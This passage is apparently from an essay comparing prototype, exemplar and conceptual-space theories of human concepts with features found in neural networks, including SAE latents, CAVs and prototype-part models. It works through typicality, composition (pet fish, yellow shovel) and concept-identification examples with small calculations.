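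People also understand sentences about typical members of a category faster, and name the category faster when they see such a member, as Vemuri, Shah and Varma note in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024). In one of Rosch's experiments, participants heard a category's name and then decided whether two items were the same. When the items were identical, hearing the name first sped up responses to good examples of the category and slowed responses to poor ones.

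People are unsure whether borderline items belong to a category at all. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students about 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" on two occasions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, and many gave a different answer the second time. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that people change their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time. We would expect this hesitation if membership is a graded match to a summary.

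### Counting shared attributes

How often people see a member of a category, such as a robin, has some effect on how typical they consider it, but *Nature of Categories* points out that people see rugs as often as tables and still consider tables much more typical furniture. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that typical members of a category share many attributes with its other members and few with members of other categories. The term "family resemblance" comes from Wittgenstein's comparison of games to a family, whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways without all having the same nose.

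To calculate a family-resemblance score, count how many members of the category have each attribute, then add up the counts for the attributes of the item in question:

score(i) = Σₐ nₐ,

where the sum runs over the attributes a of item i, and nₐ is the number of members that have attribute a. Here is the calculation for five birds and a short, invented list of attributes.

| Bird | Attributes, with the number of birds that have each | Score |
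|---|---|---|
| Robin | feathers 5, flies 4, nests in trees 3, small 2, sings 2, red breast 1 | 17 |
| Sparrow | feathers 5, flies 4, nests in trees 3, small 2, sings 2 | 16 |
| Eagle | feathers 5, flies 4, nests in trees 3 | 12 |
| Duck | feathers 5, flies 4, swims 2 | 11 |
| Penguin | feathers 5, swims 2 | 7 |

Removing "feathers" from the list would lower every score by 5 and leave the order unchanged, so the ranking doesn't depend on an attribute that all birds share.

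The other half of the hypothesis concerns cue validity, the probability that something belongs to the category given that it has the attribute. Suppose we add one bat and eight fish to the five birds. Five animals fly and four of them are birds, so flying has a cue validity of 4/5 = 0.8. Ten animals swim and two of them are birds, so swimming has a cue validity of only 0.2, and the penguin, which swims but does not fly, again scores lowest.

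Rosch and Mervis tested this by having people list attributes for items that had already been rated for typicality. The ratings correlated strongly with how widespread an item's attributes were in the category. The method depends on which attributes participants choose to list, so Goodman's objection still applies. Nobody lists "smaller than a car" for a robin, and counting shared attributes doesn't explain why. Typicality ratings also don't prove that people store a summary of the category, since theories in which people compare an item with remembered individuals can predict similar ratings.

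### A direction as a prototype

A direction in activation space can grade membership in much the same way as a prototype. Let p be the average activation of a category's members, and let x be the activation of some item. The squared distance between them is

‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖p‖² − 2(x · p).

The term ‖p‖² is the same for every item. If all activations also have the same length, only x · p varies, and the items closest to the prototype are those with the largest dot products. An SAE latent's activation also increases with a dot product, except that it stays at zero for items whose dot product is small.

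The match breaks down when activations differ in length. Suppose the prototype lies at 4 on a scale along the direction. An item at 8 has twice the prototype's projection, but it is as far from the prototype as an item at 0. A prototype has a centre, whereas a direction always has room for a more extreme example. Researchers often avoid this problem by using cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both lists of numbers:

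cos(x, p) = (x · p) / (‖x‖ ‖p‖).

This suggests a test. If a feature is a human-like concept, it should respond more strongly to typical members of the category than to atypical ones. We can rank the members by typicality and by the feature's response, and compare the two rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

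For example, suppose people rank the five birds in the order of the table, while a feature responds most to the eagle, then the duck, the robin, the sparrow and the penguin. Both rankings put the penguin last, as the least typical bird, but the other four birds are each two places out, so Σd² = 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2.

### Human categories without human typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They combined Rosch's two sets of ratings with McCloskey and Glucksberg's, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They put each item into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded its activations at every layer. They also examined each model's static embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer processes them.

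They began with the boundaries between categories. They used k-means to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, and compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is (I − E) / (H − E), where I measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, E is the value of I expected by chance, and H is the larger of the two groupings' entropies, which measure how finely each divides the items. Identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0. AMI averaged about 0.55 across models at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

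These scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best of many layers. The results for static embeddings are also unclear. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45, but most of their scores for individual models and datasets are below 0.15.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues ranked items by the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation with human typicality judgments was mostly below 0.2. The main exceptions were Word2Vec and the text component of CLIP, neither of which is a large modern language model. Word2Vec, a 2013 program that gives each word a single list of numbers, scored between 0.35 and 0.44 on the three datasets. The text component of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, scored between 0.28 and 0.53.

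The layers that were best at separating categories were often worse at ranking their members by typicality. On Rosch's 1973 items, BERT-large's correlation with human typicality ratings was 0.38 for static embeddings and −0.12 at the layer with the best clusters. A layer can therefore separate birds from furniture without placing robins closer to "bird" than penguins.

Image classifiers may do even worse. Vemuri and colleagues collected at least 20 images for each item in 27 categories, averaged the activations across each item's images, and compared the result with the average for its category. The best vision model reached a mean correlation of 0.146 with human typicality, compared with 0.429 for the best language model. Inception-V3, the type of classifier on which Ghorbani and colleagues found their highly coherent clusters, scored 0.015.

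Shani and colleagues think that language models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping C of items X by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from their group's centre),

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that the groups reveal about which item is which, and β sets the weight of the second term. For 48 items in eight groups of six, I(X; C) = log₂ 48 − log₂ 6 = 3 bits. Lower values of L are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But k-means chooses clusters to keep items close to their centres, so it has a built-in advantage over groupings that people formed for other reasons. This result is much weaker evidence of a difference between models and people than the typicality correlations.

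### Do SAE latents recover typicality?

If SAE latents are closer to human concepts than raw activations are, they should do better on these tests. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak repeated the comparison with sets of active latents. Let S(w) be the set of latents that are active on a word w. They measured the similarity of two words by the Jaccard index,

J(w, w′) = |S(w) ∩ S(w′)| / |S(w) ∪ S(w′)|,

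the number of latents the words share divided by the number active on at least one of them. If "robin" activates 40 latents, "bird" activates 50, and they share 30, the index is 30/60 = 0.5.

The table shows how well each measure recovered human categories at its best layer. For models with several SAEs, it gives the highest score.

| Model | AMI, raw activations | AMI, best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 |
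| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

For three of the Gemma models, the best of six SAEs scored higher than the raw activations, but many of the six scored lower. Overall, the latents offered no reliable advantage, and their correlation with human typicality was close to zero in most categories. They matched the model's own similarities much more closely, so the SAEs had captured some structure, but not that of human typicality ratings.

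These experiments don't quite test prototype theory's prediction that a "bird" feature will respond *more strongly* to robins, because the Jaccard index records only whether each latent is on or off. A latent with a value of 9 for "robin" and 2 for "penguin" would count as on for both. Word length also affects the score, because models split many words into pieces and the researchers pooled the latents from all the pieces. A longer word that activated 70 latents and shared the same 30 with "bird" would score 30/90 = 0.33 instead of 0.5, no matter how typical the bird was.

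Similarity to the category's name is also only a proxy for typicality. The word "bird" occurs in different sentences from "robin", so its activation need not lie at the centre of the activations for individual birds. Measuring similarity to the average member instead may not help much, since Vemuri and colleagues tried both methods on language models and got comparable results. Both studies used only open models, because researchers need access to activations, and neither compared its results with the typicality judgments that the same models give in words.

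### Asking the models

Models can agree with people much more closely when researchers ask them for typicality judgments. Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge how typical books were of their genres and how typical tweets were of the Democratic or Republican party. Its judgments matched people's at least as well as those of earlier methods, which needed extensive training on large text collections.

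Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the typicality of items in eight categories from 1 to 10. They averaged ten ratings per item and compared the averages with how often people name the item when asked to list members of the category. The mean correlation was 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. Some of this variation may come from the human data, because the Portuguese data came from children and the German data from only 20 people. The prompt also explained typicality, using robins and penguins as an example, so the model did not have to infer what to rate.

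*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tests the quantities behind family resemblance using generics, which are general statements like "tigers have stripes". Models estimated how likely a member of the category is to have the attribute, and how likely something with the attribute is to belong to the category (the attribute's cue validity). Across 64 statements, individual models' estimates correlated with people's at 0.38–0.85 for the first probability and 0.34–0.77 for cue validity. Some models' estimates thus track people's well on both halves of Rosch and Mervis's hypothesis, while others' don't.

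How closely models match people depends heavily on whether the models rate given properties or generate their own. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models rated how strongly they related nouns to 14 named aspects of experience, and the strongest models came close to the highest agreement that the human data allow. When models had to generate properties themselves, the best correlation was about 0.38, against a human ceiling of 0.97. Rosch and Mervis relied on properties that people generated, so a model could rate typicality well and still list very different attributes from those people list.

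Agreement is also lower in tasks that involve less familiar comparisons. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether the sentence "X is a type of Y" was more predictable to models when X was the kind of Y that people named most often than when it was the kind they named least often. The models did only moderately well, and worse when people named many kinds. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested agreement on typical and atypical events. Only one of 28 model set-ups, GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning, scored above 0.4 on both, where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement.

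Low correlations inside a model therefore don't show that it lacks information about typicality. GPT-4o-mini may have more of this information than the open models, or the open models may store it somewhere other than in the similarity between "robin" and "bird". Asking an open model for typicality ratings and then searching its activations for a direction that predicts them would help distinguish these explanations.

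### The pet fish problem

The best-known philosophical objection to prototype theory concerns how concepts combine. People understand new phrases, apparently because a phrase's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that prototypes don't combine in this way. For example, a guppy is a very typical pet fish, but not a typical pet or a typical fish. Since the prototype of "pet fish" does not follow from those of "pet" and "fish", they concluded that concepts cannot be prototypes. *Quantum Measurement, Entanglement and the Warping Mechanism of Human Perception* (2025) traces the problem to a 1981 paper by the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith.

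Osherson and Smith criticized fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. The theory's standard rule sets a thing's membership in "A and B" to the lower of its memberships in A and in B. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.4 and a fish to degree 0.6, the rule makes it a pet fish to degree 0.4, but people would rate it near 1.

Adding directions together doesn't solve the problem. If p is the direction for pets and f is the direction for fish, the natural direction for pet fish is p + f, and

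x · (p + f) = x · p + x · f.

Suppose a guppy scores 3 on "pet" and 4 on "fish", while a dog scores 9 on "pet" and 0 on "fish". Adding the scores gives the guppy 7 and the dog 9, so the dog counts as the better pet fish.

Defenders of prototypes reply that people do more than add or multiply. Hampton proposed that they merge the attributes of both concepts, give each a new weight, and drop the ones that conflict. Pets are often furry, but fish live in water, so people drop "furry" when they think of a pet fish. They may also add attributes they know from actual pet fish, such as living in a bowl. The philosopher Jesse Prinz gave a similar account, in which people first look for a stored memory of the combination and combine the prototypes only if they don't find one. He argued that people need to be able to build a concept from its parts, but don't have to do so every time.

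This reply is plausible as psychology, but it also changes what we should expect of features, because a good combination will sometimes lose properties of its parts. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) divides the properties of a combination into those that carry over from its parts, those that are new and those that disappear. For example, a peeled apple is still sweet but no longer red.

### The yellow shovel

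Bolik and colleagues looked for the same problem in SAE latents. A shovel doesn't become less of a shovel when someone paints it yellow, so "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They took 200 nouns and put up to five compatible adjectives in front of each. If F(t₀) is the set of latents active on the noun alone and F(tₖ) is the set active on the same noun after k adjectives, the lost-latent rate is

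R = |F(t₀) \ F(tₖ)| / |F(t₀)|,

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". If "shovel" activates 60 latents and 27 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the rate is 27/60 = 45%.

The rates were typically between 20% and 60%. They were lower in early layers and, with one adjective, levelled off at around 50% in deeper layers. The first adjective usually caused the largest single loss, and adding the remaining adjectives raised the rates by roughly another 20%. Mentioning a shovel's colour in the text could therefore remove half of what an analyst had labelled as the network's response to a shovel.

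SAEs don't have to behave this way. Bolik and colleagues also built artificial activations by adding known features together, and SAEs with enough latents mostly kept the latents for both features when two were combined. Real activations may not be simple sums like these. Some SAEs also have a simpler problem. They allow only a fixed number of active latents, so a new latent can become active only if an old one drops out.

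The model may still represent the shovel even when a latent is lost. In the middle layers of most models, about 50–80% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. In the Gemma models, many of these were close to zero at the noun, so the network had not strongly suppressed them. Bolik and colleagues also considered whether a specific latent might replace a more general one, but the Gemma SAEs, whose training is meant to reduce this, lost latents at similar rates to the others.

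Hampton's account offers another way to judge these losses. If "shovel" activates a latent for grey metal, that latent perhaps ought to turn off for "yellow shovel". A human-like set of latents would lose more for "chocolate shovel" than for "yellow shovel", because people would cancel more of a shovel's usual properties. The lost-latent rate alone doesn't distinguish sensible cancellations from arbitrary ones, but losing half the latents after adding an ordinary adjective is hard to explain as sensible cancellation.

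### Conceptual spaces

The problems with adding directions suggest that a single direction may not be enough to represent a concept. Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, proposed that people represent concepts in spaces with several domains, such as colour, shape and size. Each domain has its own dimensions, which for colour are hue, saturation and brightness. A property like "yellow" is a convex region of one domain, so any colour between two yellows is also yellow. A concept like "shovel" combines regions from several domains, with weights that can change with context.

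Prototypes produce convex regions naturally. Suppose each colour has a prototype, and every point belongs to the nearest one. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q if ‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖², which simplifies to

2x · (q − p) < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

This condition holds for all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The region around p contains the points that meet such a condition for every rival prototype. It is therefore the overlap of several one-sided regions, which is always convex. A single direction with a threshold also defines a convex region, but that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it has no centre to serve as the best example.

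In Gärdenfors's framework, adding "yellow" to "shovel" changes the colour region but not the shape or use. The framework can also explain why red hair isn't the colour of a fire engine, since "red" selects the reddest part of the range that hair can have. It replaces the vague notion of overall similarity with stated dimensions, as Goodman demanded, but it still needs background knowledge, because the dimensions of "pet" and "fish" don't by themselves imply that pet fish live in bowls.

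### Concepts on curved surfaces

Language models seem to arrange some concepts in more than one dimension. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B while varying the day, colour, temperature or year in a sentence. The days of the week formed a loop. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as another dimension. Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface like these a manifold, although Bhalla and colleagues admit that applying the word to real activations is "partly hope".

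These shapes affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly. This is better evidence than a picture of a loop, which could be a by-product of the sentences they chose.

A simplified circle shows why a single direction isn't enough to represent the days of the week. If the seven days sit at equal intervals around the circle and are scored by how far they point towards Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, Monday and Friday −0.22, and Saturday and Sunday −0.90. These scores grade the days well enough as examples of "Wednesday", but they don't distinguish Tuesday from Thursday. The average of all seven days lies at the centre of the circle, where there are no days. "Wednesday" can therefore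 have a prototype in this space, but averaging the days loses the circular structure of "day of the week".

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found that they spread such a shape over many overlapping latents, each covering a small stretch, although a few latents active along the whole shape could represent it. For the years, many latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who examined one of these latents might see an odd collection of dates and miss the timeline.

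Latents that belong together need not point in similar directions, so comparing directions often fails to group them. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered the temperature and colour groups, and also revealed a group that tracked uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things. When a concept is spread across several latents, a typicality test on individual latents would examine the wrong unit.

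### Typicality and features A, B and C

**Feature A**, which fires on black-and-white stripes, passes if it responds more strongly to a zebra's bold stripes than to a worn pedestrian crossing and people rank the two in the same order. It plausibly would. The network hardly uses A, but as with perceptual coherence, that doesn't affect the result.

**Feature B**, which fires when a person is close to railway tracks, does better under prototype theory than under perceptual coherence. Its scenes share a person, rails and a short distance between them. People could rate how well each scene fits "a person close to railway tracks", and B passes if it fires more strongly for someone between the rails than for someone at the edge of a platform. But a prototype would be a poor guide to *danger*, because the most dangerous scene has the person closest to an oncoming train and may be quite unlike the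 average scene. A direction suits danger better because danger increases towards an extreme.

**Feature C** fires on wet pavement, a wedding party and a close-up of a keyboard. People can't rate how typical these are of a category they can't identify, and if they listed attributes for each photograph, the lists would have little in common. C therefore doesn't qualify as a human-like concept by this standard. It could still be one piece of a larger pattern, like a latent that fires on every tenth year, and an analyst would then have to find the other pieces to make sense of its examples.

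## Exemplar theory and concepts given by examples

Someone who sees an ostrich for the first time might recognise it as a bird because it looks like an emu they once saw, even though it looks little like an average bird. Exemplar theory holds that people generally classify things this way, by remembering individual members of each category, known as exemplars, and assigning a new item to the category whose remembered members it most resembles. The theory is appealing for interpretability because analysts usually use examples to show what a feature responds to.

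### The context model

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They proposed that a new item reminds people of similar items they have stored, and that the probability of putting it in category A is

P(A) = (summed similarity to A's exemplars) / (summed similarity to all exemplars).

To find the similarity of two items, we give each dimension, such as colour or size, a value of 1 if the items match on it and a value between 0 and 1 if they don't, and then multiply the values. One serious mismatch can therefore outweigh any number of matches. A mannequin has a person's shape, size and clothes, but we don't classify it as a person, because the value for "alive" is close to 0, which makes the product close to 0 too.

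Multiplying also means a close resemblance to one exemplar counts for more than a moderate resemblance to several. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. An item that differs from one exemplar on one dimension and from another on three has a summed similarity of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. An item that differs from both on two dimensions has a summed similarity of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although both items average two mismatches per exemplar.

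Medin and Schaffer tested this by having 32 people learn to sort nine cards into two categories. The cards showed shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. If we write 1 or 0 for each dimension, the cards were:

- **Category A:** 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- **Category B:** 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

In category A, 1 is the most common value on every dimension, so the prototype is 1111. The card 1110 is closer to it than 1010 is, and a prototype model predicts that people will find 1110 easier to learn. But 1110 is one step away from two cards in category B (1100 and 0110), whereas 1010 is one step away from two cards in its own category and none in B. With mismatches at 0.3, the context model gives

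P(A) for 1110 = 1.57 / (1.57 + 0.64) = 0.71

P(A) for 1010 = 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.30) = 0.85.

Participants made an average of 4.9 errors on 1110 while learning and 3.3 on 1010, so the card further from the prototype was easier.

The context model also explains two findings that psychologists had taken as evidence for prototypes. First, people classify a prototype they have never seen about as well as the items they trained on. The model predicts this because a prototype usually resembles many stored members of its category and few of any other. Second, over several days, people's accuracy falls faster on the trained items than on the prototype. Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as making different items seem more alike, which affects trained items more because some of them closely resemble members of the other category. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition,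 and Typicality* extends the approach to typicality, so a robin could be a typical bird because it resembles many remembered birds.

### Nosofsky's generalized context model

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to items that vary continuously. In his generalized context model, similarity falls exponentially with distance:

s = exp(−c d).

Here d is the distance between two items and c determines how quickly similarity falls. To calculate d, we add up the differences on each dimension, giving each one an attention weight w:

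d = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so this formula preserves Medin and Schaffer's rule of multiplying similarities across dimensions. The probability of assigning an item to category A is still its summed similarity to A's exemplars divided by its summed similarity to all exemplars.

Suppose items vary on a single dimension, c = 1, and a person has stored two exemplars of category A, at 0 and 10, and one of category B, at 5. The average of each category is 5, so a prototype model can't separate them. For a new item at 0.5, the exemplar model gives

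P(A) = (e⁻⁰·⁵ + e⁻⁹·⁵) / (e⁻⁰·⁵ + e⁻⁹·⁵ + e⁻⁴·⁵) = 0.607 / 0.618 ≈ 0.98.

The item at 0.5 is very close to one of A's exemplars, and it doesn't matter that the other is far away. An item at 5 has a probability of only about 0.01 of going into A. These results depend on c, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If c is 0.1, the item at 0.5 has a similarity of 0.95 to the exemplar at 0, 0.64 to the one at 5 and 0.39 to the one at 10, and its probability of going into A drops to 0.68. That is barely more than the two-thirds it would be if the item were equally similar to all three exemplars, two of which belong to A.

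### Do people really store exemplars?

Much of the evidence for exemplar theory comes from small artificial categories like the nine cards, which people may be more likely to memorise. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) tracked participants' answers as they learned. When the categories were small and poorly differentiated, an exemplar model fitted the answers best, even early on. When the categories were larger and better differentiated, a prototype model had a strong advantage early on and lost it only slowly.

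The design with five cards in one category and four in the other became standard. *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), also by Smith and Minda, reanalyses 30 data sets collected with it, from eight articles published over 20 years. It argues that the design encourages memorising because the categories have little structure, are hard to learn and contain few items. Medin and Schaffer's own results also suggest that the categories are hard to learn, since only 19 of their 32 participants sorted all nine cards without an error within 16 attempts.

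Across the 30 data sets, the exemplar models fitted better only because they reproduced people's advantage on training items. Other models fitted equally well once Smith and Minda gave them the same ability. Nosofsky (2000) replied in *Exemplar representation without generalization?*, but the experiments' dependence on one design remains a good reason not to generalise from them to concepts like "bird" or "danger".

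Gregory Murphy, who with Medin had argued in 1985 that theories hold concepts together, concludes in *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?* (2016) that there is no exemplar theory of human concepts in a broad sense. He accepts that exemplars matter in some judgments and in category-learning experiments, but argues that nobody has proposed an exemplar explanation for a number of important findings about concepts. Metapsychology's review of his earlier book, *The Big Book of Concepts*, lists some topics he thought exemplar theory handled poorly, including how infants learn concepts and how people draw inferences from one member of a category to others.

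Behaviour that looks like exemplar memory may not require stored exemplars. *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* points out that a summary can include correlations between properties, such as the tendency of small birds to sing, as well as the properties themselves. Because an individual exemplar is a pattern of correlated properties, such a summary can produce the same effects. This matters for neural networks, which usually keep no copies of their training photographs. We can't conclude that a network retrieves stored exemplars just because its answers fit an exemplar model.

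### Natural photographs

A fairer comparison of the two theories needs categories people actually use. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) had 2,570 people sort 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, such as birds, cats and trucks. This produced 511,400 judgments, about 50 per photograph. People disagreed more about the blurrier photographs, which gave the researchers graded judgments to predict.

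They represented each photograph in five ways, including as raw pixels and as activations from two image classifiers, and fitted prototype and exemplar models to each representation. Prototype models that could adjust the weight of each dimension predicted people's answers about as well as exemplar models did, even though they compared a photograph with one average per category instead of 1,000 stored images. The choice of representation mattered much more than the choice of model. Both kinds of model did well with the classifiers' activations and poorly with raw pixels.

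Battleday and colleagues used simulations to show why exemplar models lose their advantage when there are many dimensions. In the example with exemplars at 0, 5 and 10, suppose we add a second dimension equal to the squared distance from 5. A's exemplars are now at (0, 25) and (10, 25), and B's is at (5, 0). A's average is (5, 25), which is far from B's, so a prototype model can now separate the categories. A network's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so there are many more chances for one to help separate the categories.

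The result may also be partly due to how the networks were trained. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that training pushes a classifier to arrange its last layer so that flat boundaries separate the categories, which suits prototypes. But prototype and exemplar models also performed similarly on raw pixels, which involve no such training. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer exemplars for everyday visual categories, at least for those a network has learned to name.

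### One concept in several clusters

Exemplars are more useful for properties that cut across a network's categories. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a classifier that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The classifier may place the tigers and zebras at opposite corners of its space, with the lions and cows at the other two. A flat boundary can then separate each animal from the others, but no flat boundary can separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones, as a CAV for stripes requires.

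Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the CAV's single direction with a region that can contain several clusters. The user supplies N examples with the property and N without it. For an activation h, the method calculates

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σᵢ κ(h, nᵢ),

where pᵢ and nᵢ are the activations of the examples with and without the property, and κ is a measure of similarity. If ρ is positive, h is in a part of the space where examples with the property are more concentrated. This is very close to the context model, except that it subtracts the two sums instead of dividing. Since comparing h with every example is slow, the researchers actually use a classifier that keeps only some of them.

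They tried the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. It recognised labelled properties in new inputs more accurately than CAVs did, especially in later layers. For each class, they also compared the share of examples that fell inside a property's region with the share that people had labelled as having the property. The table gives the correlations and those for TCAV scores.

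| Network's task | Correlation for regions | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird species | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison is not quite fair to TCAV, which estimates whether a property would raise a class's score, not how often the property is present. For example, TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings, which is wrong about crows but could accurately describe how the network responds. Conversely, a region can match people's labels perfectly even if the network never uses the property.

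Showing the inputs that activate a unit most, which is the usual way to explain it, can also miss some of its clusters. Suppose a unit activates at about 9 for zebras and 7 for striped shirts. The nine strongest examples will probably all be zebras, so an analyst will label the unit "zebra". Sampling examples from each cluster, or from the whole range of activation, would reveal the shirts.

### Image parts as evidence

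Some networks use examples in the calculation itself. A prototype-part network compares parts of a photograph with patterns it has learned, and the explanation for its answer is that *this* part looks like *that* pattern. The patterns have no names, so they may be recurring visual details that a person would not recognise as concepts.

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combine this approach with a concept bottleneck model, in which the network has to pass its information through named properties. A segmentation network first cuts the photograph into parts, such as the hair and nose of a face. The model converts each part into a list of numbers, z, and compares it with a limited set of prototypes, each with its own list eⱼ. It gives prototype j the weight

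qⱼ = exp(z · eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(z · eₖ).

Each prototype also has named properties, such as "blond hair" and "wavy hair". The model assigns the part the properties of the prototypes with the most weight and bases its final answer on those properties alone.

Halfway through training, Colamonaco and colleagues replace every prototype with the most similar image part from the training data. Each "prototype" is then a piece of one photograph, which a psychologist would call an exemplar. The calculation also fits exemplar theory. If every prototype either has a property or lacks it, the probability that a new part has the property is the sum of exp(z · eⱼ) over the prototypes that have it, divided by the sum over all of them. This is the context model's formula with a different measure of similarity. The main difference is that the network keeps a small selection of examples, whereas in exemplar theory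 people can draw on every member they remember.

Keeping real image parts lets a user check what a property stands for in the model. The user can look through a table of the stored parts and their properties, and delete or relabel any part whose properties are wrong. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this by training a model to read pairs of coloured digits after mislabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s, which left some of the stored digits with the wrong label. Deleting those digits raised the accuracy of the model's digit labels from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them in a separate test raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Users of an ordinary bottleneck model have no comparable way to find and fix such errors.

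With clean labels, the model was as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck model on digits and slightly less accurate on photographs of faces, where it identified 78.5% of the properties correctly, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary model. Storing more parts improves accuracy but gives the user more to check. The method also blanks out everything outside the part being compared, which should help with the repeated backgrounds that people overlooked in the railway experiments.

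A mislabelled digit is easy to spot, but many properties are harder to check. In the table for faces, one image of a nose has the labels "big nose" and "pointy nose", and one patch of skin has "heavy makeup", "no beard" and "pale skin". A user can confirm that these labels fit, but can't tell from the picture what another face must share with it to count as similar.

### Shiny tubes and aeroplanes

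In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2023) argues that this difficulty affects every method that identifies concepts by their instances. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning. An analyst sees only part of the extension, and many meanings are compatible with that part.

Räz gives the example of network dissection, a method that finds the region of a picture where a unit is most active and compares it with regions labelled, for example, "airplane". Researchers used it to argue that a network trained to recognise airfields and hangars had learned the concept of a plane. But the same region can show several things at once, and where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If every plane in the pictures is a shiny tube with bars and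 nothing else is, a detector of such tubes will give the same result as a detector of planes on every example.

Adding examples helps, but it can't settle the matter completely. Suppose there are N possible pictures and an analyst has checked k of them. Each unchecked picture could belong to the category or not, so

2ᴺ⁻ᵏ

different categories fit everything the analyst has seen. With only ten possible pictures, six of them checked, there are already 16. Network dissection has a further limitation, because it can only choose from a fixed list of labels. If "shiny tube" isn't on the list, "airplane" may win simply because it is the best option available.

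A supporter of exemplar theory might reply that the examples don't merely point to a concept, because together with similarity they are what the concept consists of. But this moves the uncertainty to the attention weights. Suppose a person has stored a shiny object with wings as a plane and a dull object without wings as something else, and now sees a shiny pipe. Let c = 4. If shininess has a weight of 0.9 and wings 0.1, the pipe is at distance 0.1 from the plane and 0.9 from the other object, and

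P(plane) = e⁻⁰·⁴ / (e⁻⁰·⁴ + e⁻³·⁶) ≈ 0.96.

If we swap the weights, the probability falls to 0.04. The stored examples are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the concept without the weights.

Räz proposes two remedies but tests neither. The first is to combine methods with different weaknesses, following a slogan from population biology that "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". For instance, an analyst could use both CAVs and feature visualisation, which generates an artificial picture that strongly activates a unit. Feature visualisation can go wrong in the search for this picture, whereas CAVs involve no such search, so if both methods point to planes, that is better evidence than either alone. However, a person still has to recognise what the generated picture shows, and anyone who sees a plane in the photographs may well see one in the picture too. For problems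 of meaning, the methods are therefore less independent than they seem.

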